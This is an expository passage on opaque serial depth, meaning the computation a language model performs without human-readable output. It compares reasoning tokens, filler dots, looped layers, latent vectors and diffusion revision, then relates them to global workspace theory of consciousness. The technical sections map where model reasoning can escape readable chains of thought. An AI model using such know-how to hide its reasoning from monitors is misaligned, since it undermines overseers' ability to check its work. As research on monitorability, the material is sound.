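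Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through anything people can read. In an ordinary transformer, people can read the tokens, so the path stays within a single forward pass. The gates in this definition handle numbers instead of bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding up many numbers therefore takes several rounds, as combining the swaps does.

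Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first hidden layer there is only one input, so there is nothing to add. One multiplication and one replacement give a depth of 2.
- In the second, each neuron has four inputs. One round of multiplications, two rounds of additions and one replacement give 4.
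- The output needs one round of multiplications and two of additions, which gives 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, because a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. The true depth here is 1, because the network has a single input. Its output is therefore a function of one number, made up of straight-line pieces, and the definition allows one gate to compute any such function. Larger networks have many inputs, so this shortcut does not work for them, but nobody knows how far their bounds are from the true depth.

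For Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate bounds that rise from 4,490 for the smallest model, which has 26 layers, to 11,662 for the largest, which has 62. The two models in between have bounds of 6,206 and 8,754. The length of the text has little effect, and doubling it adds only 8 to the smallest model's bound.

These figures are not directly comparable with the hundred or so steps that a brain can fit into half a second, because the units are different. A neuron can sum thousands of inputs in one of those steps, while a circuit of two-input gates needs ten or more rounds to do the same. The figures also do not show how many steps of reasoning a model can chain in one pass, since a single step, such as a multiplication stated in words, may take many layers of a network.

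Comparisons between kinds of network are more informative. Let L be the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the vectors. Up to a constant factor, the opaque serial depth is at most

L × (log T + log D) for a transformer, and
(L + T) × log D for a recurrent network.

In a transformer, information can move to a later position only by going up a layer, so the number of layers limits how many such moves it can make unless it passes through an output token. A recurrent network passes its internal state from each position to the next within the same layer. With 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, information can make about 100,000 moves in a recurrent network but at most 60 in a transformer. The brain is also recurrent, so it has the same advantage.

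Depth rises even more if a transformer feeds its final vector back into its first layer in place of a written token. A thousand rounds of this latent reasoning would raise the bound on depth to about a thousand times that of a single pass. "Opaque" means only that people cannot read the intermediate results. Later passes can still use them, so processes within a model with high opaque serial depth may have plenty of access to them.

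Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide what counts as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that developers could apply before training a model. An output counts as a break in the opaque path if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people understand, and developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed the model so that it treats the output as a different kind of data. The text still counts even if later training makes it unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that doesn't depend on how training turns out.

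They also allow more powerful gates, up to 10²⁶ of them, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. One gate can therefore do several of the earlier operations. Their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure of 4,490 for the same model, so figures for different models are comparable only if they were calculated by the same rules. No open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by Sheffield and colleagues' rules. Less information is available about closed models. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the quote includes no figure for either.

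Their examples also show that a computation can run step by step without having great depth. Mamba, a type of language model, normally updates an internal state one token at a time, like a recurrent network. But a parallel method gives the same result, with extra depth that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Mamba's depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's, for much the same reason that 1,024 swaps need only 10 rounds.

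Conversely, a model can have great depth that contributes little to its reasoning. In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, and together the runs add about 12,200, most of the model's total. The procedure has no learned parameters and handles very little information, so it could hardly be used to work through a plan or a proof. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure and suggest that a better one might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

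## What reasoning tokens supply to a transformer

When a model writes "21" while working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it adds a serial step to the computation, because the next forward pass can start from that result.

The token also stores the result, so the model doesn't have to work out 4 + 17 again. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fangwei Zhu and two colleagues trained a small model on synthetic tasks. The model's answers depended causally on the intermediate values it had written, but it could also learn to keep such values in tokens that were not words, so storage doesn't require language.

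Writing a token also requires choosing one option. Just before the choice, the model might give most of the probability to 21 and a little to 20 and 31. The program picks one token, and the alternatives remain only in the vectors that attention can still read.

The written 21 is also available to every later pass. This resembles global availability, so the success of reasoning tokens does not by itself show that depth is responsible. Researchers have tried to separate these contributions by giving models some of them without the others.

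### Answers with and without reasoning tokens

The simplest experiment is to give a model the same problems with and without written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) reports this comparison for three open models on five benchmarks: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The models could write up to 2,048 tokens when allowed to reason; otherwise they had to answer directly, within 32 tokens on most benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning tokens, then with them.

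| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Reasoning tokens made a very large difference in mathematics and almost none on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush preregistered the hypotheses, although some results for one model were already in. One hypothesis was that reasoning would not help with shallow questions or would even make the answers worse, but the answers did not get worse. The smallest model did much worse on HumanEval with reasoning, and this remains unexplained.

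Kurtulush sorted the problems by number of steps to connect the gains to depth. Without reasoning tokens, the largest model solved about 54 per cent of GSM8K problems with up to three calculation steps, 18 per cent of those with four to six, and 7 per cent of those with seven or more. With reasoning tokens, it solved more than 90 per cent in every group. On MATH, Kurtulush used the number of equations as a proxy for depth. As that number increased, accuracy fell from 45.5 to 15.4 per cent without reasoning tokens, but only from 88.3 to 82.7 per cent with them.

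The serial-depth view predicts this pattern, but other explanations also predict a decline. If a model gets each hidden step right 80 per cent of the time, it will get seven in a row right only 21 per cent of the time, however many layers it has. Compounding errors like these could explain the gradual fall on MATH. The sudden drop after three steps on GSM8K looks more like a depth limit, though only 14 problems had seven or more steps. Kurtulush's measure also counts calculations that don't depend on each other, so it reflects the amount of work as well as the depth. The paper reports a similar gradient for HumanEval, but those figures average about 16 per cent, while the same model scored 62.2 per cent overall in the same condition, so they are best set aside.

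The study has other weaknesses. The models are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and were trained to write out their reasoning, so forbidding it may handicap them for reasons unrelated to depth. Kurtulush also assigned each benchmark a type of problem from complexity theory, then had another model classify a sample of the questions. The model's labels matched these types for 96 per cent of the GSM8K questions and 87 per cent of the MATH questions, but for only 59 per cent of the MMLU questions and less than 5 per cent of those in ARC-Challenge and HumanEval. After correction for chance, overall agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against a target of 0.7. Kurtulush labelled GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", a term that describes how a problem behaves as its input grows, but GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps.

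The models' training data may also have included MMLU and ARC-Challenge questions, in which case the lack of a gain there is weak evidence of how deep the questions are. But memorization is a poor explanation of the gains in arithmetic, because reasoning tokens still added 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers.

This evidence does not separate the effect of depth from the effects of the other things a token supplies. The models that reasoned had more forward passes, more stored results and more text to read back. Kurtulush accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of writing down intermediate results from that of extra computation.

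### Filler tokens

Replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens gives a transformer extra computation without the content of the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by putting a row of dots where the chain of thought would have been, varying its length from zero to that of the longest chain of thought collected for the question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that the dots did not help the commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, as they should have if computation were all that mattered.

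Pfau and his two colleagues showed that some transformers do not have this limit. They trained small four-layer networks on a puzzle called 3SUM. The network is given a list of numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in each digit, ignoring carries, so 10 counts as 0. In this list, 10, 73 and 27 do. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, networks with a row of dots before the answer reached 100 per cent accuracy. Networks that answered at once reached 66 per cent, close to guessing, even after five times as many rounds of training.

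The transformer can use each dot to add a different pair of numbers, all in the same layer. In the next layer, it searches at each dot for a third number that cancels the pair, then checks at the answer position whether any dot has a match. This method requires many sums but only a few sequential steps.

The networks did not learn this method when trained on dots alone, and scored about 71 per cent. They needed training examples with the pair sums written out. When Pfau and colleagues instead used examples in which each written step depended on the one before, the networks failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Dots cannot replace such steps because each layer processes all the dots in parallel, so the computation at one dot cannot use another's result from the same layer.

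### Why padding adds width but not depth

Theorists call meaningless extra tokens, such as dots, padding. Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, and because the dots are the same for every question, they carry nothing from the last layer back to the first. A result can therefore pass through no more layers than the network has, however many dots there are. The dots do add more vectors at each layer, which gives the network more room to work on several things in parallel. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) compares this to making a circuit wider.

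*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof uses the blanks as storage. If a question concerns k positions in an input of length n, nᵏ blanks are enough to give each combination of positions its own blank. In 3SUM, for example, each triple of numbers could have its own blank.

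Width can matter within that limit. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that padding lets a transformer with limited numerical precision compute functions it otherwise could not. In the paper's experiments, two-layer networks with padding learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, while those without it appeared unable to learn this.

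As far as anyone knows, a transformer also needs more depth to go beyond TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with padding and repeated layers can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly, if the number of repetitions grows as a power of log n. Unless NC = P, reasoning tokens let a transformer solve still more problems, but the model has to produce the tokens one at a time.

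### Filler in large models

Newer models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues credit this finding to Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who tested versions of Gemini and Claude. On questions that require looking up three facts in a row, 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent.

Brauer and colleagues extended the finding to two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and examined their internals. One task requires a chain of calculations. A typical problem includes the equations ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, where ab and da are single variables, and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to calculate 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. Filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31 to 61 per cent. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised it from 54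 to about 72 per cent.

The gain on the equations is surprising if filler dots add no depth, since each step depends on the one before. Brauer and colleagues' readings of the model's vectors suggest an explanation. With or without dots, the intermediate values appear in order by layer, the first ones in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. Without dots they appear at the answer position, while with dots they are spread over many positions. When the model writes its reasoning, each value instead appears just before the position where the model writes it. So the four steps seem to fit into the existing layers, and the dots probably give the model more room to do them reliably. The comparison covers only one task, and Brauer and colleagues describe it as visual.

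They also tested whether the model uses the information stored at the dots. They took two questions with the same number to add but different facts, such as Mozart's age and someone else's, and copied the vectors at the dots from one run into the other. The answer to the question the vectors came from rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. In a task with two facts to add, copying only the 12 positions where the first fact usually showed up had 93 per cent of the effect of copying every dot position. This is strong evidence that the dots store particular results and that the model's answer depends on them.

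Storing the results was not always enough to produce the right answer, though. When DeepSeek V3 got the two-fact sums wrong, both facts were usually still detectable at the dots, but their sum was missing. The later layers may have read both numbers but failed to combine them.

Some gains from filler do not come from computation on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind varied with the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. For one model, Qwen3-235B, the gain on multiplication persisted in one setting even when they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Those positions had no access to the problem, so the filler must have helped in another way, perhaps by shifting attention. In Brauer and colleagues' tasks,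 however, filler placed before the question did not help, which fits the idea that the model used the dots in those tasks for computation specific to the question.

### What frontier models solve without reasoning tokens

Baherwani and colleagues also measured how well 13 recent models answer with no reasoning. The two tasks were arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models in per cent.

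| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

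If these figures are right, GPT-5.5 can do five to seven nested operations almost perfectly without writing any of them down. The number of steps at which reasoning tokens become necessary therefore depends on the model, and for the best models it is now well above the three at which Qwen-2.5-32B began to fail.

The figures warrant some caution because Baherwani and colleagues could turn off reasoning only through a setting that each provider offers, and could not check how the provider ran the model. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it scored 90.6 per cent on multiplication instead of 99.3. They also warn of selection effects for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, because their providers do not let users write the start of the model's reply. This warning applies to the largest gain in the table, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

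Multiplication is also a weak test of depth. It is in TC0, and a model usually writes the seven- or eight-digit product as several tokens, so it gets more than one pass. Qwen3.5-397B multiplies almost perfectly but fails at most of the nested arithmetic, which shows that performance on one task is a poor predictor of performance on the other.

Training can also change how much a model can do in one pass. Yuntian Deng and colleagues, whose work Baherwani and colleagues mention, gradually removed the written steps from a model's training examples. The model then solved more than half of GSM8K with no visible reasoning, a higher score than any of Kurtulush's models achieved without it. Deng's model had no extra layers, so some of the gap between answers with and without reasoning tokens must come from how developers train models rather than from limited depth.

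### Latent reasoning and looped layers

Other methods add depth without using words. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the model's final vector back in as input in place of a written token. Unlike a token, the vector can carry several candidate results at once. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), the model still chooses discrete tokens, but from a set of abstract symbols that are not words.

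A looped transformer, such as Jonas Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model of 2025, repeats a block of layers before it produces a token. Looping adds depth without adding parameters or positions, so the model has to keep its intermediate results in the vectors it already has, whereas reasoning tokens provide extra storage. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites a theorem that a looped transformer can reproduce what another transformer does with T reasoning tokens by looping T times, but its width has to grow in proportion to T. The extra width presumably stores what the other model would have written in its reasoning tokens.

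Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma provides some evidence about the forced choice. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a blend of word vectors weighted by each word's probability. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model's opaque serial depth could be up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model if people cannot read these blends, but only 1.1 times if they can. The higher figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

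Engels and colleagues then cut each blend down to its eight most probable tokens, or to those with a probability above 3 per cent. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming did not fall. Most of the tokens above 3 per cent were guesses at the final text at the same position or close by. So DiffusionGemma seems to gain little from being able to pass on a rich vector. But even the reduced blend can hold several alternatives, so the experiment does not show that a model loses nothing by settling on one token. Engels and colleagues expect that models with a different design or training could make more use of their vectors, since DiffusionGemma's design pulls the blends towards ordinary words.

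Written tokens, Coconut's vectors and loops all add depth by bringing intermediate results back to an early layer, where many more of the model's processes can use them. This matters for the access view, because none of these experiments adds depth while keeping the intermediate results from the rest of the model. With filler, a result that first appears at layer 40 above a dot is available at later positions only from layer 41 upwards. Filler therefore adds no depth, but the extra parallel work and storage can still help. The table shows what each method adds to a single forward pass.

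| Method | Serial depth | Parallel work | Storage | Where the model can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | One more pass per token | One more position per token | Written symbols, and the vectors above them | All layers, at every later position |
| Filler tokens or padding | None | One more position per token | Vectors only | Higher layers only, at later positions |
| Final vector fed back (Coconut) | One more pass per round | One more position per round | Vectors, with no choice of symbol | All layers, at every later position |
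| Looped layers | One more run of the block per loop | No new positions | The existing vectors | All layers of the next loop, at the same and later positions |
| Looped layers with padding | One more run of the block per loop | One more position per blank | Existing and added vectors | All layers of the next loop, at the same and later positions |
| Rounds of revision (DiffusionGemma) | One more pass per round | The whole block at once | Current tokens and a blend for each position | All layers of the next round, at earlier and later positions in the block |

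## What conscious access is said to add

Reasoning tokens give a transformer more steps and also let the whole model read each result, so one cannot tell from their success which of the two matters. Defenders of the access view need to explain what making a result widely readable contributes, and many take their explanation from global workspace theory.

### Specialised processes and a shared workspace

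The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the late 1980s. As *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* explains, he wanted to know how a serial and very limited stream of consciousness could arise from many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. His answer was the global workspace, a small store whose contents go out to all these processes. On his theory, information is conscious while it is in the workspace.

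In 1998 Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned the idea into a model of the brain, which Dehaene and Naccache developed further in 2001. Their workspace consists of neurons with long connections and has no fixed location. The neurons are spread over many areas but are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They link the systems for perception, movement, long-term memory, attention and evaluation.

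When someone sees a digit, it sets off a burst of activity in visual areas, which attention amplifies. Workspace neurons respond by sending signals back to the visual areas, which strengthens the activity there and in turn keeps the workspace neurons active. If the burst is too short, the activity dies away before this loop can sustain itself, though it may already have passed through several specialised areas. If the burst lasts long enough, the loop sustains itself, and the neurons taking part inhibit the other workspace neurons, so one content prevails over its competitors. Dehaene later called this sudden transition ignition. Every connected system can then use the digit, and the model's term for this is broadcast.

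Dehaene and Naccache simulated a small network of this kind. When they lengthened the input slightly, the network switched abruptly from a brief burst of activity to lasting activity. They suggest that something similar explains why some people report that, when a masked stimulus lasts 40 to 50 milliseconds, they occasionally catch a glimpse that fades before they can describe it.

The theory also explains why people can report some parts of their thinking and not others. Information can enter the workspace only if neurons are actively representing it and have two-way connections with workspace neurons. When someone multiplies 32 by 47, her goals and intermediate results meet both conditions. Her knowledge that 2 × 7 = 14 is probably stored in the strengths of connections between neurons, so she can report the 14 but not how she got it.

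### Three functions and a later distinction

Dehaene and Naccache asked which operations people can perform only on information they are conscious of. They proposed three and described this part of their article as more speculative than the rest.

One function attributed to conscious access is holding information over time. The influence of a masked stimulus on later responses usually disappears within a few hundred milliseconds. Visual illusions provide less obvious evidence. When two objects of equal length look unequal, people who reach for one immediately open their fingers to nearly the right width. If they have to wait before reaching, the illusion starts to affect their grip. Dehaene and Naccache infer that the accurate size information was unconscious and was lost during the wait.

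Conscious access is also said to let people combine operations in new ways. Philip Merikle and two colleagues showed participants the word GREEN or RED, then immediately asked them to say whether a string of characters was green or red. People normally answer faster when the word matches the colour. When the two differed on 75 per cent of trials, participants who could see the word learned to expect the other colour and became faster on those trials. When the word was masked, participants were still faster when it matched the colour.

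The last ability that conscious access is said to add is starting an action intentionally. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they cannot see anything in part of their visual field. Some can still point to objects there as accurately as healthy people, so a weak signal probably doesn't explain their condition. But they do this only when someone insists that they guess, and never reach for such an object on their own initiative.

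Deliberation needs all three. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a person has to remember that 10 × 24 is 240 while she works out that 7 × 24 is 168, use the results of multiplication in an addition, and start each step without a prompt.

In 2017 Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that the word "consciousness" covers two different kinds of processing, which they named C1 (global availability) and C2 (self-monitoring, such as feeling unsure of an answer). They held that either can occur without the other. For example, someone may report a result and use it freely while badly misjudging how likely it is to be right. The 2001 account had listed correcting errors among the things people cannot do unconsciously. On the 2017 account, that claim does not follow from global availability alone, so whether noticing an error requires awareness is a separate question.

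### Flexible routing and serial depth

A system can have serial depth with very little flexibility. Many websites protect a password by scrambling it, scrambling the result, and so on for many thousands of rounds. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the calculation is very deep. But it is always the same calculation, and no other process can use the result of, say, round 500.

Someone looking at a red mug shows the opposite combination. She can name its colour, point to it, judge whether it would hold a pint, or think of a word that rhymes with "mug". If each of these counts as one mental operation, each answer has a depth of one. But she can answer questions nobody has asked her before, so what she sees must be available to whichever process the question requires.

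A workspace might be useful because it lets processes share results through fewer links. Suppose a mind has 20 specialised processes, and any of them may need to send a result to any other. Giving each process a separate one-way link to every other would take 20 × 19 = 380 links. If each process instead has one link to a central workspace and one link back, 40 are enough. For n processes the numbers are n(n − 1) and 2n, so adding a twenty-first process would take 40 new links in the first design and 2 in the second.

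A message sent through the hub has to cross two links instead of one, and a small hub can handle only a few messages at a time, whereas 380 separate links can all carry messages at once. The pairwise design is therefore faster than the hub and at least as flexible. The hub's advantage is that it needs less wiring, so global availability does not strictly require a workspace.

More steps can replace some of the wiring. If the 20 processes form a ring, with each linked only to the next, 20 links are enough, though a message may take 19 steps to arrive. But every process along the way must pass the message on unchanged, and something must determine which process acts on it. A longer chain does not supply these routing abilities, which the password calculation lacks despite its thousands of steps.

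This suggests why people can't reach 408 by waiting, even though the brain has time for many more neural steps. Dehaene and Naccache propose that a series of operations can run unconsciously only if the specialised systems for it are already suitably connected to each other, through evolution, development or practice. On this proposal, the difficulty of a computation does not determine whether people can do it unconsciously. Recognising a face takes a great deal of computation but has its own pathway, while 21 − 8 takes very little and still requires conscious effort.

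The proposal would be more convincing if researchers could tell in advance which pathways exist. If the only sign of a pathway is that people can do the task without awareness, no result could count against the theory. Dehaene and Naccache do make riskier predictions. They say that someone who has consciously prepared even a complex new task can perform it on a stimulus she does not see, but that an unseen stimulus cannot determine which task she performs.

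### The exclusion task

The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed a task in which automatic influence and deliberate control lead to different answers. The experimenter flashes a word, such as "market", then shows its first three letters and asks the participant to complete them with any other word, such as "march". Participants usually avoid the flashed word when they see it clearly, but when they report seeing nothing, they tend to use it more often than chance would predict, as if it had come to mind and they had no way to reject it.

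Sandberg, Del Pin and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task*, checked how much people see when they fail in this way. Sixteen participants completed 308 trials each. The word appeared for up to 200 milliseconds between two rows of random letters. After completing the stem, participants rated their experience of the word as none, a weak glimpse, almost clear or clear. On trials with no word, they wrote the word chosen by the computer 12 per cent of the time, which is the chance level.

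Participants wrote the forbidden word more often than chance when they reported no experience of it, and almost as often when they reported a weak glimpse. They wrote it less often than chance only when their experience was clear or almost clear. So failure to exclude a word does not prove that someone was completely unaware of it. Fisk and Haase (2015), commenting on the experiment, point out a related problem with many studies of unconscious perception. Researchers have to establish that their measure of awareness detects all conscious perception.

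The glimpse ratings are only weak evidence against the access view, because participants had been told to choose that rating when they could not say what they had seen. They were aware that something had appeared but not of which word it was, and they needed to know the word. The result supports a link between control and awareness of the relevant information, but not the idea that any experience, however slight, is enough.

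The philosopher David Rosenthal raises a more serious objection in *Consciousness and its function* (2008). Participants are told to avoid a word they have just seen, so if they believe they saw no word, writing "market" does not seem to them to break the rule. The experiment may therefore show only that people apply an instruction about seen words to words they know they have seen. The same could be true of the colour experiment, since someone who thinks no word appeared has no reason to expect the opposite colour.

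### Learning across a gap

Trace conditioning avoids this objection, because participants have no rule to follow. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at the eye, until some began to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning the tone continues until the puff arrives, while in trace conditioning a short silence separates the tone from the puff.

According to *Fishnition*, participants in trace conditioning, where a silence separates the tone from the puff of air, learned to blink only if they could report that the tone predicted the puff. Most work on delay conditioning, which has no such gap, suggests that people can learn without noticing the connection. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* reports a similar contrast in patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for forming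 new memories. They learned at a normal rate in delay conditioning but not at all in trace conditioning.

The participants heard the tone and felt the puff in both versions, so the difference was in their awareness of how the two were related. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* connects this with limits on the brain's wiring. The brain cannot have a ready-made circuit for every pair of events and every possible interval between them, so a person has to keep the tone in mind and treat it as a possible sign of what follows. Dehaene and Naccache's list includes both this kind of memory and the making of new combinations.

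However, an intact hippocampus may enable people both to learn across the gap and to describe what they have learned, without awareness contributing to the learning. As evidence against a link between awareness and trace conditioning, *Fishnition* cites successful trace conditioning with a masked first stimulus, and in patients in a vegetative state. *In the Blink of an Eye* also describes an argument by Peter Lovibond and David Shanks that the experiments said to show delay conditioning without awareness did not measure awareness well enough. If they are right, awareness accompanies both kinds of learning, whether or not there is a gap between the stimuli.

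### The local-global test

Another test uses sounds that break a local or a global pattern. Participants hear groups of five tones, each tone either A or B and lasting 50 milliseconds. The last tone may match the others, as in AAAAA, or break the local pattern, as in AAAAB. *Conscious processing of auditory regularities induces a pupil dilation* describes a version in which one kind of group makes up about 80 per cent of a block and the other breaks the global pattern. If AAAAB is the common group, AAAAA breaks the global pattern even though all its tones are the same.

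A listener can detect the local change by comparing one tone with the few before it, which takes well under a second. To detect the global change, she has to know which pattern has been common across many groups of tones. *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary with Context?* (Marti, Thibault and Dehaene, 2014) found that the brain's early response to breaks in short-range patterns, 100 to 130 milliseconds after the sound, did not change when a visual task distracted the participants.

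The global pattern seems to depend on awareness. In experiments summarised by *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities*, participants told to count the rare groups showed more pupil widening for those groups than for the common one. Among other participants, who listened attentively without counting, only those who noticed the pattern on their own showed the effect, so counting probably does not explain the whole result. But surprise at a broken rule may widen the pupils only once a person knows the rule. In that case, the measure reflects the knowledge and cannot show that acquiring it required awareness.

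Learning a pattern over a minute also requires the brain to keep information for longer than comparing two successive tones does. A system could remember one particular pattern for a long time without making that memory available to anything else. The test is therefore better evidence that awareness is linked to durable memory than that it is linked to flexible use.

### Signals that stop an action without being seen

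*Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconsciously Triggered Inhibitory Control* (van Gaal, Ridderinkhof and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a signal that people do not see can make them stop an action. If it can, control does not always need awareness. Participants had to press a button as fast as they could when a ring appeared, unless a certain circle came just before it. The experimenters varied the interval between the circle and the ring so that the circle was visible on some trials and invisible on others.

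After an invisible circle, participants sometimes did not press at all, and when they did press they were slower. *Consciousness and cognitive control* describes the same pattern in a related task with a signal to stop a response already under way. Brain imaging by van Gaal, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2010), in *Unconscious Activation of the Prefrontal No-Go Network*, indicates that such signals can even reach frontal areas involved in stopping a response, so activity in the prefrontal cortex does not prove awareness.

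The effect of an unseen stop signal on behaviour can be small. *Social exclusion modulates priorities of attention allocation in cognitive control*, a study with a different purpose, used a similar task with 36 participants, who could not identify the hidden signals better than chance. They still responded correctly, by pressing, on more than 99 per cent of trials with these signals. The signals did slow their responses, but the statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.036).

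These participants also knew what the stop signal meant and had seen it on other trials. *Mechanisms of subliminal response priming* (Kiesel, Kunde and Hoffmann, 2008) proposes that people prepare a set of triggers before a task, and that a stimulus then sets off the matching response whether or not they see it. In experiments the paper reviews, participants decided whether the digits 1, 4, 6 and 9 were larger or smaller than five. The masked digits 2 and 3 also affected their responses, presumably because people who are waiting for 1 and 4 prepare for the numbers in between. When the targets below five were 3 and 4, masked 1s and 2s had essentially no effect. Masked digits also didn't affect people who had been responding only to number words.

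Preparation can be broader than this suggests. In *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, Finkbeiner and Friedman (2011) had people reach towards one letter for pictures of animals and another for pictures of people. Masked pictures that participants never consciously saw during the experiment still shifted their reaches towards the corresponding letter, though later and less strongly than familiar ones. But participants had prepared to sort pictures into these categories. Masked signals can therefore travel far through the brain and trigger control, which refutes the claim that all control needs awareness. The results are still compatible with the access view that people need awareness to use information in ways they have not prepared for.

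*Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex* (2007) reports a harder case. Volunteers prepared to judge either the sound or the meaning of the next word. On some trials, an additional visual signal prompted them to prepare for the other task, and their performance suffered. The paper attributes this to unconscious processing. If that is right, an unseen signal can influence which task a person prepares for, something Dehaene and Naccache had said should be impossible. But the volunteers already knew both tasks, so the signal did not produce a new combination.

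### Report and the 2025 test

All these experiments identify awareness by asking people. Someone who reports seeing a word has already used it for one purpose, so it is less surprising that she can use it for others. Differences in brain activity between seen and unseen words may also come from preparing the report. The philosopher Ned Block argues that people may experience more than they can access and report, in which case these experiments would measure access but miss part of experience. Cohen and Dennett take the opposite position in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*.

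The correlation between report and other uses is still informative for the access view, because people might have rated a digit as clearly visible and still been no better at comparing it with five. In the masking experiment that Dehaene reviews, visibility ratings and accuracy rose sharply together.

Researchers can reduce the effect of report by studying stimuli that everyone sees and that need no response. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with 256 participants. Supporters of the workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a network's parts influence each other as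 a unified whole, and locates it mainly at the back of the brain.

Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for a few targets. If the workspace theory is right about the brain, activity in the prefrontal cortex should carry information about what people are seeing, with ignition when a picture appears and again when it disappears. Recordings from inside the skull partly confirmed this. The researchers could use prefrontal activity to tell faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy, but only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Using activity at the back of the brain, they could do it with more than 95 per cent accuracy for about as long as the picture lasted. They found hardly any prefrontal information about which way a face was turned, and generally no ignition when a picture disappeared. The rival theory's prediction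 of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain also failed.

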